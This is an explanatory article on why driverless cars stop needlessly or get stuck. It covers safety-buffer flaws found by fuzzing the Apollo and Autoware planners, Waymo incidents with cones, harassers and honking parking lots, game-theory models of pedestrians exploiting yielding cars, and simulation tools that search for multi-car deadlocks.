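Before Apollo's behavioural planner follows a lane, it checks that the car will fit. It starts with the two edges of the lane as the limits of the usable space. For each stationary object on the left, it adds a 0.4 m safety buffer to the side that faces the lane. If the buffer reaches into the lane, the planner moves the left limit inwards to match. It does the same on the right. If the remaining gap is narrower than 2.11 m, the width the software assumes for the car, the planner marks the lane as blocked.

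Suppose the lane is 2.7 m wide, the minimum for American cities, and a box stands just outside each edge. The lane is empty, but the 0.4 m buffer around each box reaches into it, leaving 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m. That is less than 2.11 m, so the lane counts as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car then stops and stays there.

The car would fit, with about 30 cm to spare on each side. A human driver would probably slow down and drive through. Slowing down doesn't help Apollo, because its buffer is 40 cm at any speed. Waiting doesn't help either, because the buffer is a hard constraint that stays the same however long the car has been stopped.

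Apollo needs 2.11 + 0.8 = 2.91 m between the boxes, so the flaw affects only narrow lanes. Autoware's buffer is 1.2 m, and roadside objects can stop it on a single-lane road up to 4.35 m wide. In a simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 m before the boxes and had not moved half an hour later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never start moving again.

The researchers also tested the arrangement with real objects, placing a cardboard box and a trash can beside a marked lane in a parking lot. For safety, a person drove the car while its lidar recorded the scene. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects correctly and produced a decision to stop in every frame.

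### How PlanFuzz finds needless stops

The researchers found these flaws with PlanFuzz, a tool they wrote for developers who have access to the planner's code. It is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers look for software crashes, which are easy to recognise. A needless stop is harder to recognise because stopping is sometimes correct, for example when there is a box in the car's lane.

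PlanFuzz therefore needs a rule for when the car should keep going, which the researchers call a planning invariant. A car following a lane should keep going if stationary objects are outside the lanes it plans to use, other vehicles are following behind it or keeping to their own lanes, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. If the planner still decides to stop, PlanFuzz reports a flaw. The researchers based the rules on ordinary driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook.

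The tool then searches for arrangements of objects that break the rule. It adds objects to a recorded driving situation and shifts them around. If a shift puts a box on the road, PlanFuzz moves the box off again, so any stop it finds is still needless. It keeps the most promising arrangements and varies them further.

PlanFuzz looks at the numbers that the code compares as well as the planner's decision, because the decision stays "go" until it flips to "stop" and so doesn't show which arrangements are promising. If one arrangement of boxes leaves a gap of 2.5 m, the planner is 0.39 m away from a wrong stop. If another leaves 2.3 m, it is 0.19 m away, so the search builds on the second arrangement even though the car would drive on in both cases. The full measure also takes into account how many branches of the code lie between a comparison and the decision to stop.

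With this guidance, PlanFuzz found Apollo's lane flaw in 165 seconds on average, compared with 1,278 seconds when it chose arrangements at random. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither the guidance nor control over where objects go found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from making a lane change it needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

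Only one of the nine was probably a programming mistake. Apollo did not reset certain values between objects, so it could treat two separate boxes as a single obstruction that blocked its view. In the other eight, the code did what its programmers apparently intended, but it was too cautious. Three came from large safety buffers and five from crude ways of predicting what other road users would do.

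At a four-way stop, for example, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first and waits for them to leave. It includes any within 5 m of a lane, although even a highway lane is typically only 3.6 m wide. A bicycle parked beside the road can therefore end up on the list, and it will not leave. Apollo has a timeout for such cases, but it works only when the list contains a single vehicle or bicycle.

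Apollo also treats a stopped truck as part of a queue, rather than as an obstacle, if something stationary is just in front of it. A box in front of a parked truck is therefore enough to make the car wait behind the truck. At crosswalks, Apollo stops for a nearby pedestrian who is moving closer to the car, even one who has already crossed and is now walking towards it along the side of the road.

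These five flaws look more like shallow understanding than the lane check does. The planner has to determine whether a cyclist is waiting or a pedestrian is about to cross, and it relies on distances and angles that usually indicate the answer. In the lane check, the software has an accurate description of the scene but applies a badly chosen number to it.

A patch could fix the programming mistake. The researchers thought the other eight would be harder to fix, because a smaller buffer might make the car less safe. They suggested a buffer that varies with speed and software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, but they built neither. If the buffer shrank to 0.2 m on each side at walking pace, for example (an invented figure), the 2.7 m lane would leave 2.3 m and the car could creep through.

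PlanFuzz can find flaws in a planner, but it cannot prove that there are none. It gave the planners exact positions for every object, and most of the tests were in simulation. The planners also used rules written by programmers, which the researchers said was the norm in the industry at the time. In Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars* (2022), Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, says a box, bicycle or traffic cone may be enough to make a driverless vehicle stop dangerously. That was true of the two systems the researchers tested, but they did not test a commercial robotaxi.

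### The Waymo van in Chandler

Wan and colleagues expected commercial planners to be too cautious as well, because a single fatal crash can badly damage a company. As an example, they cited a 2021 Waymo ride in Chandler, Arizona, which the passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed two years before the cone protests in San Francisco.

The van had to turn right onto a four-lane road, but cones closed off the right lane, and it stopped before the turn. Vice reports that after about four minutes the van turned into the open lane and stopped again, partly blocking the road. About four minutes later it reversed slightly and blocked the lane completely. Construction workers soon picked up the cones, but the van did not move until Waymo's roadside crew came close, when it drove away. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, it stopped at another set of cones and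 drove off again as the crew approached, before they took over.

In a statement printed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture*, Waymo said that the van had asked for help with an unusual situation and that remote staff had given it "incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the van to get back to its route. Waymo did not say what the guidance was.

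The staff also had trouble keeping up with the van. After it made the turn, it no longer counted as stranded and had no roadside crew assigned to it, so the employee talking to Johnson had to arrange one again. When the van later drove off, she asked him, "Are we moving?" ABC17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, as surprised that nobody had ordered the van to stay put. Johnson, who had taken 146 Waymo rides, arrived about 20 minutes late but continued to defend the technology.

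Wan and colleagues suspected a planning fault because the display inside the van showed the objects around it correctly. Johnson's commentary partly supports this, since he noticed on the display that the van was planning to enter the closed lane. It may have detected each cone without recognizing that together they closed the lane. But Waymo never published the cause, and the wrong guidance makes it hard to tell which later errors were the van's own. The ride is therefore much weaker evidence than the boxes, where anyone can check the comparison in the code.

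### Testing for too much caution

Many tests of driving software look only for collisions, and a car that never moves will usually pass them. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) also counted standing still beyond a time limit as a failure. The researchers ran 20,635 simulated tests on Apollo 7.0, a later version than those in the PlanFuzz study. They found 520 hazardous behaviours, including collisions and needless stops, and traced these behaviours to 15 causes.

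One of the permanent stops needed no roadside object. Apollo makes the car halt at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, which only its stop-sign code can remove. If a failed lane change makes the car replan its route just after its front has crossed the stop line, Apollo switches to ordinary lane following. The stop-sign code is then no longer running, so the wall stays in place and the car never moves again.

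Another fault stopped the car from changing lanes because the lane centres were 8 cm too far apart. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the centres is less than half the width of one lane plus half the width of the other plus 0.3 m. For two 3.5 m lanes, the limit is 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 m. The measured distance was 3.88 m, so the car never reached its destination.

In a third case, the car got stuck behind a stopped vehicle near an intersection, where Apollo forbids changing lanes. According to Apollo's documentation, the car should take a new route after a long wait, but Kim and colleagues found that the code did not include this feature.

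They patched four of the 15 causes, including the ones behind the stop-sign and lane-change faults. The problems disappeared without obvious side effects. So at least some needless stops are ordinary software faults that the company can fix without accepting more risk.

A planner can also be too cautious without stopping. In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) started with situations in which Apollo 7.0 took the best path, then added cones or vehicles that left this path open. They divided the map into 2 m squares and flagged the new path as a possible mistake if the old and new paths shared 60% or less of all the squares they crossed between them.

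Across six driving tasks, each tested for four hours, Decictor flagged 63.9 cases on average. The researchers all agreed that 38.7 of them were clearly worse choices, but in the others the new path may have been reasonable. In one case, a car 2.1 m wide treated a 3.5 m lane as impassable because of two obstacles that were not in its way. Decictor gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings, so these errors came from the later stages of the driving system, which include the lane-blocked check.

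Newer work also measures whether a car sets off again. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a "go success rate", the share of stops after which the planner moves off when it should. But a good result in one situation may not carry over to others. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that most of eight open driving systems could pass a difficult test and then fail an easier one of the same kind. A planner that gets through a narrow gap might still stop at a wider one.

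A cautious planner can still be unsafe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on 14 driving skills in simulation. It passed six, mostly by driving very cautiously. In 71% of cases, it waited several more seconds after a pedestrian had used a crosswalk. But when pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. Its overall crash rate was about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. It also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

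## People who exploit the car's caution

Cardboard boxes stopped Apollo because its safety buffer was badly chosen, but a person can stop a robotaxi without any software error by standing in front of it. The sensors detect the person, and the car correctly waits because every path forward would break the hard constraint against driving through a space that someone occupies. Anyone who knows this can use it to cross the street sooner, delay a stranger or trap the passengers.

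### When it pays to step out

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. Stepping out instead of waiting saves 10 seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. If *p* is the probability that the car fails to yield, stepping out gains 10 − 10,000*p* seconds on average, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1 in 1,000.

If one human driver in 200 is drunk or looking at a phone, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car loses 40 seconds on average, so it makes sense to wait. If a robotaxi fails to yield only once in 100,000 times, the pedestrian gains 9.9 seconds on average by stepping out. Pedestrians who know that a car will always yield have a reason to step out every time.

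The figure of 10,000 seconds is less than three hours, which is far too low for a serious injury. At 10 million seconds, or about four months, the threshold falls to 1 in a million. But no figure deters a pedestrian from stepping in front of a car that always yields, because the pedestrian multiplies it by a zero chance of being hit. Pedestrians are limited instead by the car's braking distance, since even a perfect driving system cannot stop for someone who steps out within it.

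One pedestrian delays the car by a few seconds. If a new one steps out every 8 seconds and each takes 10 seconds to cross, the car never moves. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

### Two early predictions

Adam Millard-Ball makes the economic version of this argument in "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. A summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), compares crossing a street to the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes the full paper's two versions of the game. A pedestrian facing a human driver yields and loses, since the driver may be inattentive and the pedestrian has far more to lose, while a pedestrian facing a self-driving car asserts the right to cross and wins.

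Millard-Ball expected that self-driving cars would therefore be slow in dense city centres, and that some of their passengers would switch to walking or cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off the sidewalks or giving the streets over to pedestrians. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the argument holds only if people can tell which cars drive themselves. They can recognise Waymo's cars by the conspicuous sensors on the roof.

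In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described how pedestrians and drivers interact near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before stepping out, pedestrians look for a sign that the driver has seen them. They will also wave through a driver who has waited a long time to turn. Brooks thought a driverless car that could not take part in these exchanges would have to be a "very wimpy" driver and might be stuck at a busy crosswalk for hours. He also asked whether people would tease such cars by pretending to step off the kerb. He wrote that they don't try this with human drivers because there would soon be repercussions.

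The gridlock has not happened. Waymo's cars could hardly cover over four million miles a week if pedestrians crossed in front of them whenever they could. Robotaxis are still a small part of traffic, so someone who steps out in front of one may meet a human driver in the next lane. Many people are also considerate, or don't think saving 10 seconds is worth the trouble. The game shows what a purely selfish pedestrian would do, but experiments are needed to find out how many people behave like that.

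### Experiments on bullying

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave people a financial reason to be selfish. Each online participant drove a virtual car towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other end. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

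For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car was always cautious and backed off if they drove onto the bridge out of turn. Sixteen of them took advantage of this at least once, and all 16 did it again. One explained that the car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair, so most of them knew they were driving unfairly.

With another 37 people, the car retaliated in the round after a participant bullied it. It took the bridge first and blocked it for about 18 seconds, so the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. If the participant then kept to the rules, the car went back to cooperating. The researchers call this a Stackelberg punishment. The car picks the strategy that earns it the most among those that hold the other player's earnings to a set limit, assuming the other player responds as well as possible. This is milder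 than blocking the bridge for good, which would hurt the bully most but would also keep the car from getting across.

In this group, 31 people bullied the car at least once, and 17 of them (55%) did it again, compared with 100% in the control group. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0016). The car also honked when it retaliated, so some of the effect may come from the honking.

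This probably wouldn't work on a street, because the punishment depends on the same person meeting the same car again a moment later. A pedestrian who has held up a robotaxi walks away, and if the car then blocked the road as punishment, it would mostly delay the traffic behind it.

The participants were also playing for money in a game where nobody could get hurt. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) observed people on real streets who had no such incentive. The researchers fitted an ordinary car with fake lidar and a "Driverless Vehicle" sign, and the driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat. In five studies over four years in three countries, they recorded ten cases of what they call griefing, a term from online gaming for harassing other players by using the game's own rules in unintended ways. The term suits robotaxis well because the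 harassment often relies on the car's rule about stopping.

Some of the griefing was playful and some was aggressive. Ten cases in four years don't suggest that it was common, and the researchers presented them as examples, not as a measured rate. A human was driving the car the whole time, so these people were reacting to their belief that nobody was driving it.

People may also exploit such cars more as they get to know them. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), people drove repeatedly among simulated autonomous cars that moved in ways meant to make the human drivers slow down. This worked at first, but by the end the drivers passed the autonomous cars significantly more often. They had practised to expert level beforehand, so they probably didn't pass more often just because they got better at using the simulator.

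### How closely drivers cut in

Waymo's recordings of real traffic offer some evidence that human drivers leave less space when they cut in front of its cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of a human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of the human drivers. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

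Drivers may cut in closer because they expect the Waymo to give way, or because they have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. It's unclear which, because the recordings don't show what a driver intended.

Two other results make deliberate bullying look less likely. Gaps under 5 m, the most aggressive kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). The typical driver who cut in was also going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was already growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The Waymo also keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may affect where people cut in. The two-metre difference seems real, but it is weak evidence that people are taking advantage of the car.

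### Blocked and attacked passengers

In the cases on public roads that have caused the most alarm, people blocked the car to harass its passenger rather than to save time. In September 2024 a man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street in San Francisco, left, and came back with a second man. They demanded the phone number of the passenger, identified as Amina V. KQED reports that this went on for a few minutes while the car's screen displayed a message that help was coming. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that an operator told her the company had seen the men through the car's cameras.

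The car stayed put after the men left and drove on only after she pressed the support button. The rule against driving into people explains why it stopped, but not why it didn't leave once they were gone. Perhaps it needed a person to release it, as the cars with cones on their hoods may have.

Waymo told KQED that such situations were "exceedingly rare" and that it gave about 100,000 rides a week. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week, so if the rate has not changed, about four times as many of these situations now occur. Waymo advises passengers to stay in the car unless they urgently need to get out, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story in the AI Incident Database.

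Crowds can have the same effect without threatening anybody. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a night in San Francisco's Marina District when men climbed onto a Waymo while others cheered. At one point three of the cars were stuck. People blocked one car and sat on it, and it couldn't leave until the police cleared the crowd.

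The most serious case came in January 2026, when a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco. He punched the windows, tried to open the locked doors and shouted that he would kill them for giving money to a robot. Fulop called 911 and Waymo's support line. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says Waymo told Fulop it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began to cheer the attacker on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. A police report supports Fulop's account.

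This case helps separate caution from a lack of understanding. The driving system may well have been unable to tell an attacker from a pedestrian standing too close. But Fulop was on the phone to people who could, and the car still didn't move because the company's policy ruled it out. Under the same policy, a driving system that recognized the attack would also have stayed put.

### Fifty cars to a dead end

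People can also exploit a fleet without standing in front of its cars. In July 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for internet pranks, got 50 people to go to what he called the city's longest dead-end street and order a Waymo at the same time. He described the result on X that October. When the cars arrived, nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged the people who had ordered them a $5 no-show fee. Waymo responded by switching off rides within two blocks of the street until the next morning.

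Walz called the prank the first "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests that can each look normal. Each car correctly accepted an order, drove to the address and waited for a passenger. The only sign of trouble was the number of orders, which the company's dispatch system could detect but a single car could not. Walz thought Waymo had handled the surge well and compared it to the end of a big concert.

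The prank is therefore weak evidence of how well the cars understand the street. A human taxi company would also have sent its drivers there, though some would probably have called the office when they saw the queue.

### Why people bully human drivers less

People sometimes block or attack human drivers too, and nobody seems to have compared how often this happens to them and to robotaxis. But a human driver is a riskier target, partly because the pedestrian can't be sure the driver isn't drunk, tired or furious. In the game above, this uncertainty keeps *p* above the threshold. Good drivers also benefit from it, because a stranger can't tell them from bad ones.

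A driver who is teased may also shout angrily or get out of the car. In the bridge experiment, a single slow round stopped 14 of the 31 bullies. A driver under attack can leave. According to the New York Times report on Fulop, as Slashdot quotes it, a taxi driver would simply have driven away. A driver can judge that the man at the window is dangerous, reverse a few metres and go round him, and may have a legal defence if the man gets hurt.

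Of the reasons pedestrians give way to cars, engineers are most likely to overlook sympathy. The pedestrians in Brooks's neighbourhood waved patient drivers through because they could see a person waiting. People feel no sympathy for an empty driver's seat, and they don't seem to feel much for passengers in the back.

Lights and displays on the outside of the car can replace some of the missing signals. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) analysed 620 publications on the subject in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* and found that the field has converged on simple visual cues that make the car's intentions clear. These cues can replace a driver's nod, but they don't give people a reason to get out of the way. They may even reassure a prankster that the car has detected them.

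### The price of a credible threat

The obvious remedy is a car that doesn't always yield. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) uses a model called Sequential Chicken to work out what this would involve. A pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross, and at each step both choose to go fast or slow. The model works backwards from the possible endings, so the value of each position depends on the four that could follow it. In the solution, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to.

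Suppose, as before, that in a single encounter either side loses 10 seconds by yielding, and that a collision is as bad for either as losing 10,000 seconds. If the car refuses to yield with probability *q*, the pedestrian loses 10,000*q* seconds on average by going ahead and 10 by waiting. The two are equal when *q* is 1 in 1,000, so the car has to drive on at least that often to deter the pedestrian. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian goes ahead 1 time in 1,000. Both therefore go ahead and collide in one encounter in a million. A fleet designed to drive on this often would hit somebody about once a week if it had a million such encounters a week (an invented figure).

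Camara and Fox don't recommend programmed collisions, which they call clearly unethical, and they note that the law might treat one as premeditated. They suggest replacing the rare, terrible penalty with a frequent, mild one. In their example, something as unpleasant as losing 20 seconds would deter the pedestrian if it happened half the time. They mention horns and jets of water as ideas under debate, but they propose that the car come uncomfortably close. It isn't clear whether the law allows a company to make pedestrians uncomfortable on purpose, even to keep traffic moving.

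*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model on a small real vehicle that carried one passenger at no more than 0.2 m/s. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times, taking small steps so that they also moved slowly. In the 572 recorded moments when the two were heading for a collision, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%, so a vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield can make progress.

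The participants were not very frightened of the car, though. Their behaviour fitted the model best if they considered a collision no worse than losing 3 seconds. Somebody who felt that way would step out to save 10 seconds even if the car were certain to hit them. The low speed partly explains this, as does the passenger, who held a switch that could stop the car at once. The passenger had to use it three times, and each time the participant admitted to testing the passenger on purpose. This suggests that a milder threat may not deter people, because everyone will know that a robotaxi has excellent brakes, and some will want to test them.

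Such a threat would do even less against someone like Fulop's attacker, who was not trying to cross the street. The car would actually have to push past him. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether the legal standards for self-defence can apply to a machine at all. One reader replied that if passengers could order a car to drive at people, somebody with a stolen phone could use it as a weapon. A car that pushes past people would be harder to trap, but more dangerous to anyone it misjudges. A person hammering on the window may want to hurt the passengers, or may be trying to warn them that a child has fallen under the wheels.

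Better understanding would help here, and for now it would have to come from people. Philip Koopman said in Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* that an ordinary remote worker would probably need longer to work out what was happening than a threatened passenger has. A team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, but the industry has not settled who would be responsible for what they did. In Fulop's case, though, six minutes was long enough for somebody to look through the cameras and check whether the car could safely back away.

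Waymo has made its cars less timid in ordinary traffic. Bindley reports that they used to wait at a stop sign if another driver arrived at the same time, but by late 2025 one driver who had been behind two of them compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. A robotaxi can take its turn at a stop sign fairly safely because the other driver can see it move and brake, but someone leaning on the hood wouldn't have enough space or time to get out of the way if the car moved.

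## Cars with the same software that set off or block one another

Robotaxis can also cause trouble without a prankster when they meet one another. In the summer of 2024, empty Waymo cars honking in a San Francisco parking lot kept the neighbours awake, and in December 2025 Waymo cars blocked other Waymo cars at dark junctions. In both cases the cars were following a rule that had caused little trouble on a smaller scale.

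### The parking lot on Second Street

In late July 2024, Waymo's cars began waiting between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets. The company had recently programmed them to honk if another car reversed too close to them. This makes sense in traffic. *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) describes a Waymo that honked at a garbage truck backing towards it at a red light. The truck's driver may not have seen the car, and the honk gave the driver a chance to brake.

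The honking at the lot started on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. In NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up*, one neighbour said it began with "a couple of honks here and there" and got worse as more cars arrived. It was worst at around 4 am and in the evening rush hour. Residents' videos showed cars filing into the lot and backing into spaces, which appeared to make the other Waymos honk. Waymo replied that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, Randol White, who lived next door, objected to the word "briefly" because he heard the horns several times a day and at all hours.

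Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived above the lot, started a round-the-clock livestream of it on 5 August, after the horns woke her at about 5 am. By 14 August Waymo had announced a patch. In CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, Waymo says the rule worked well in the city but that the company "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

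The patch did not end the honking. The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* gives Tung's account of what happened next. On the first night, several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac next to her building, got stuck in a queue and honked. Waymo stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac. After a couple of quiet days, so many cars came back at once that a line formed in the road outside the lot. One car reversed towards those waiting behind it. The next car honked and reversed too, prompting the car behind it to do the same, and so on down the line.

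The Verge suggests that the patch silenced the cars only inside the lot. This would explain why the noise returned in the cul-de-sac and the queue, which were both outside the lot.

On Monday 19 August Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, joined Tung's livestream to apologise. He said Waymo had added the honk to prevent collisions, including ones that would not be its cars' fault (Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*). According to NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco residents speak out as Waymo works to stop honking issues*, he also said the software did not identify the neighbouring car as another Waymo, so the car honked as it would at a human driver.

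Nihalani also announced that all the cars now had a further update. Digital Trends calls it the second patch, while NewsNation counts at least two updates before the relapse, which may include the change to the cul-de-sac. According to NBC Bay Area, the fixes stopped the cars from honking at each other "in and around this lot", so Waymo may just have enlarged the quiet zone. The company told Pena that it would love a feature that identifies other Waymos. Such a feature would address the cause more directly, because it would also work in other lots.

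### Why the lot was louder than the street

Suppose 40 cars return to the lot in one night, and each backs into a space close to 3 parked cars. If each of those 3 cars honks once, that makes 40 × 3 = 120 honks. If all 40 cars return between 3 and 5 am, the neighbours hear an average of one honk a minute for two hours.

Now suppose that the same 40 cars spend 10 hours on the streets, and that each meets a vehicle reversing too close to it once in 100 hours. That makes 40 × 10 / 100 = 4 honks, in different parts of the city. All these figures are invented, but they show how the same rule can work well in traffic and become unbearable in a lot. Few vehicles reverse towards a robotaxi on a street, but every car arriving in the lot has to reverse to park, and can then honk at later arrivals. The first car to arrive parks in silence, which fits the neighbour's impression that the noise grew with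 the number of cars.

The rule, as Waymo described it, made a car honk in response to a reversing car, not to the sound of a horn, so one honk could not directly cause another. The neighbouring cars honked each time a car backed in, which is enough to explain the noise inside the lot. The press nevertheless often described the honking as a chain reaction. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* used the phrase for the first phase, before the queue formed in the road.

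The queue outside seems to have been a chain reaction, which the cars passed on by reversing rather than honking. Suppose 10 cars are waiting and the first one backs up. If the second car only honks, there is one honk. If it also backs up, the third car honks and backs up, and so on down the queue, so the first car's movement produces 9 honks. Switching off the horns would have let the neighbours sleep, but the cars would still have backed up one after another.

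Waymo has not explained why the waiting cars reversed. They may have been restoring the safety buffer in front of them, which is sensible for one car but shrinks the buffer of the car behind. The two phases may not be fully distinct. Tung noticed that the honking escalated when cars bunched up in the lot, so short chains may have formed there too. Nobody seems to have published a count that matches each honk to a movement.

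The honking is some evidence of shallow understanding. People honk at a reversing driver because the driver may not be looking. A Waymo has sensors facing in every direction, so it doesn't need another Waymo to honk at it, and a human parking attendant would have worked this out after the first few cars. The software applied its honking rule without checking whether anyone was there to hear the warning. But this was also an ordinary case of unhandled input, because the engineers had written the rule with streets in mind.

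### Waiting in a loop

In December 2025, three Waymos got stuck on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, each apparently blocking another. InsideEVs reports that someone who appeared to be a Waymo technician got into one car and moved it far enough for another to start driving. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, technology expert Ahmed Banafa says they got stuck because each car "acts independently to stay safe".

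A wait-for graph shows whether such a standstill is a deadlock. It has a dot for each car and an arrow from each car to any car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, the cars in the loop are deadlocked.

For example, car 1 wants to drive straight through an intersection and car 2 wants to turn left across its path. Car 1 detects that car 2 is about to turn and stops to let it go first, but car 2 also stops to let car 1 go first. The cars are waiting for each other in a loop, so neither moves.

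By contrast, the Waymos behind the van on Brannan Street were probably not in a deadlock. Each was waiting for the car ahead, and the first was waiting for the van. The van was not waiting for any of them, so there was no circle of waiting, and its driver could have ended the standstill by leaving.

Two human drivers at the intersection usually get out of the loop because one is more impatient and edges forward, and the other sees this and waits. Two cars with the same software may be too alike for this to happen. Suppose each edges forward after waiting 10 seconds but stops again if the other car moves. If they stopped at the same moment, they also edge forward at the same moment and both stop again, so the deadlock becomes a livelock, in which the cars keep moving and stopping but neither gets through.

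Engineers can break the tie by making the cars differ at random. Suppose each car waits for a random time between 0 and 10 seconds, and needs 1 second to detect that the other has moved. The two get in each other's way only if their waiting times are less than 1 second apart. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the chance of it happening three times in a row is less than 1%. Computer networks use a similar method when two machines transmit at once. Waymo has not published how its cars break ties. Real cars with the same software rarely arrive at exactly the same moment, so the problem is milder in practice than in this example.

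### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Most tests of driving software put one car that runs the software among vehicles that follow a script, so they can't produce a deadlock between two cars that both run it. DoppelTest, which Yuqi Huai and colleagues published in 2023, tested several such cars together. It was built around Apollo and, like PlanFuzz, kept varying the most promising test cases. But its purpose was to find dangerous behaviour, such as cars coming too close to each other, and to determine which car was responsible.

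Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, searched for deadlocks themselves. Some of these researchers had also worked on Decictor, the tool that looked for poor choices of path by a single car. STCLocker has to work out which car is waiting for which without access to the software's intentions, so it infers them from the cars' movements. It draws an arrow from car A to car B if two conditions hold:

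- Car A has been standing still, which in practice means moving at less than about 0.01 m/s for 5 seconds.
- The path that car A was following before it stopped would have crossed car B's predicted path at the same place and time.

The program then checks the arrows for a loop. The second condition matters because cars stand still for many reasons. The researchers compared this method with a simple timer that flags any car stuck for too long, and watched recordings to see which alarms were real. With one driving system, 68% of the method's alarms were real deadlocks, against 46% of the timer's. With the other, the figures were 40% and 20%.

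STCLocker also has to create situations in which deadlocks are likely. It changes the cars' routes so that more of them cross, then adjusts their starting times. If one car would reach a crossing point after 12 seconds and another after 18, the program starts the first car 3 seconds later and the second 3 seconds earlier, so that both arrive after 15 seconds. It gives priority to situations with many crossing points, similar arrival times and low speeds.

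The researchers tested two driving systems in a simulator. Roach is a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA consists of separate modules and lets cars communicate and cooperate. Groups of up to about six cars drove at a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge. The researchers repeated each two-hour run five times. They compared STCLocker with DoppelTest, which they adapted to the simulator, and with random placement of the cars.

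The table gives the average number of deadlocks that each method flagged, with the number that the researchers confirmed from the recordings in brackets.

| Method | Roach | OpenCDA | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STCLocker | 65.4 (46.4) | 122.8 (48.2) | 188.2 (94.6) |
| DoppelTest | 6.2 (5.0) | 52.6 (29.2) | 58.8 (34.2) |
| Random placement | 7.6 (5.4) | 38.0 (21.8) | 45.6 (27.2) |

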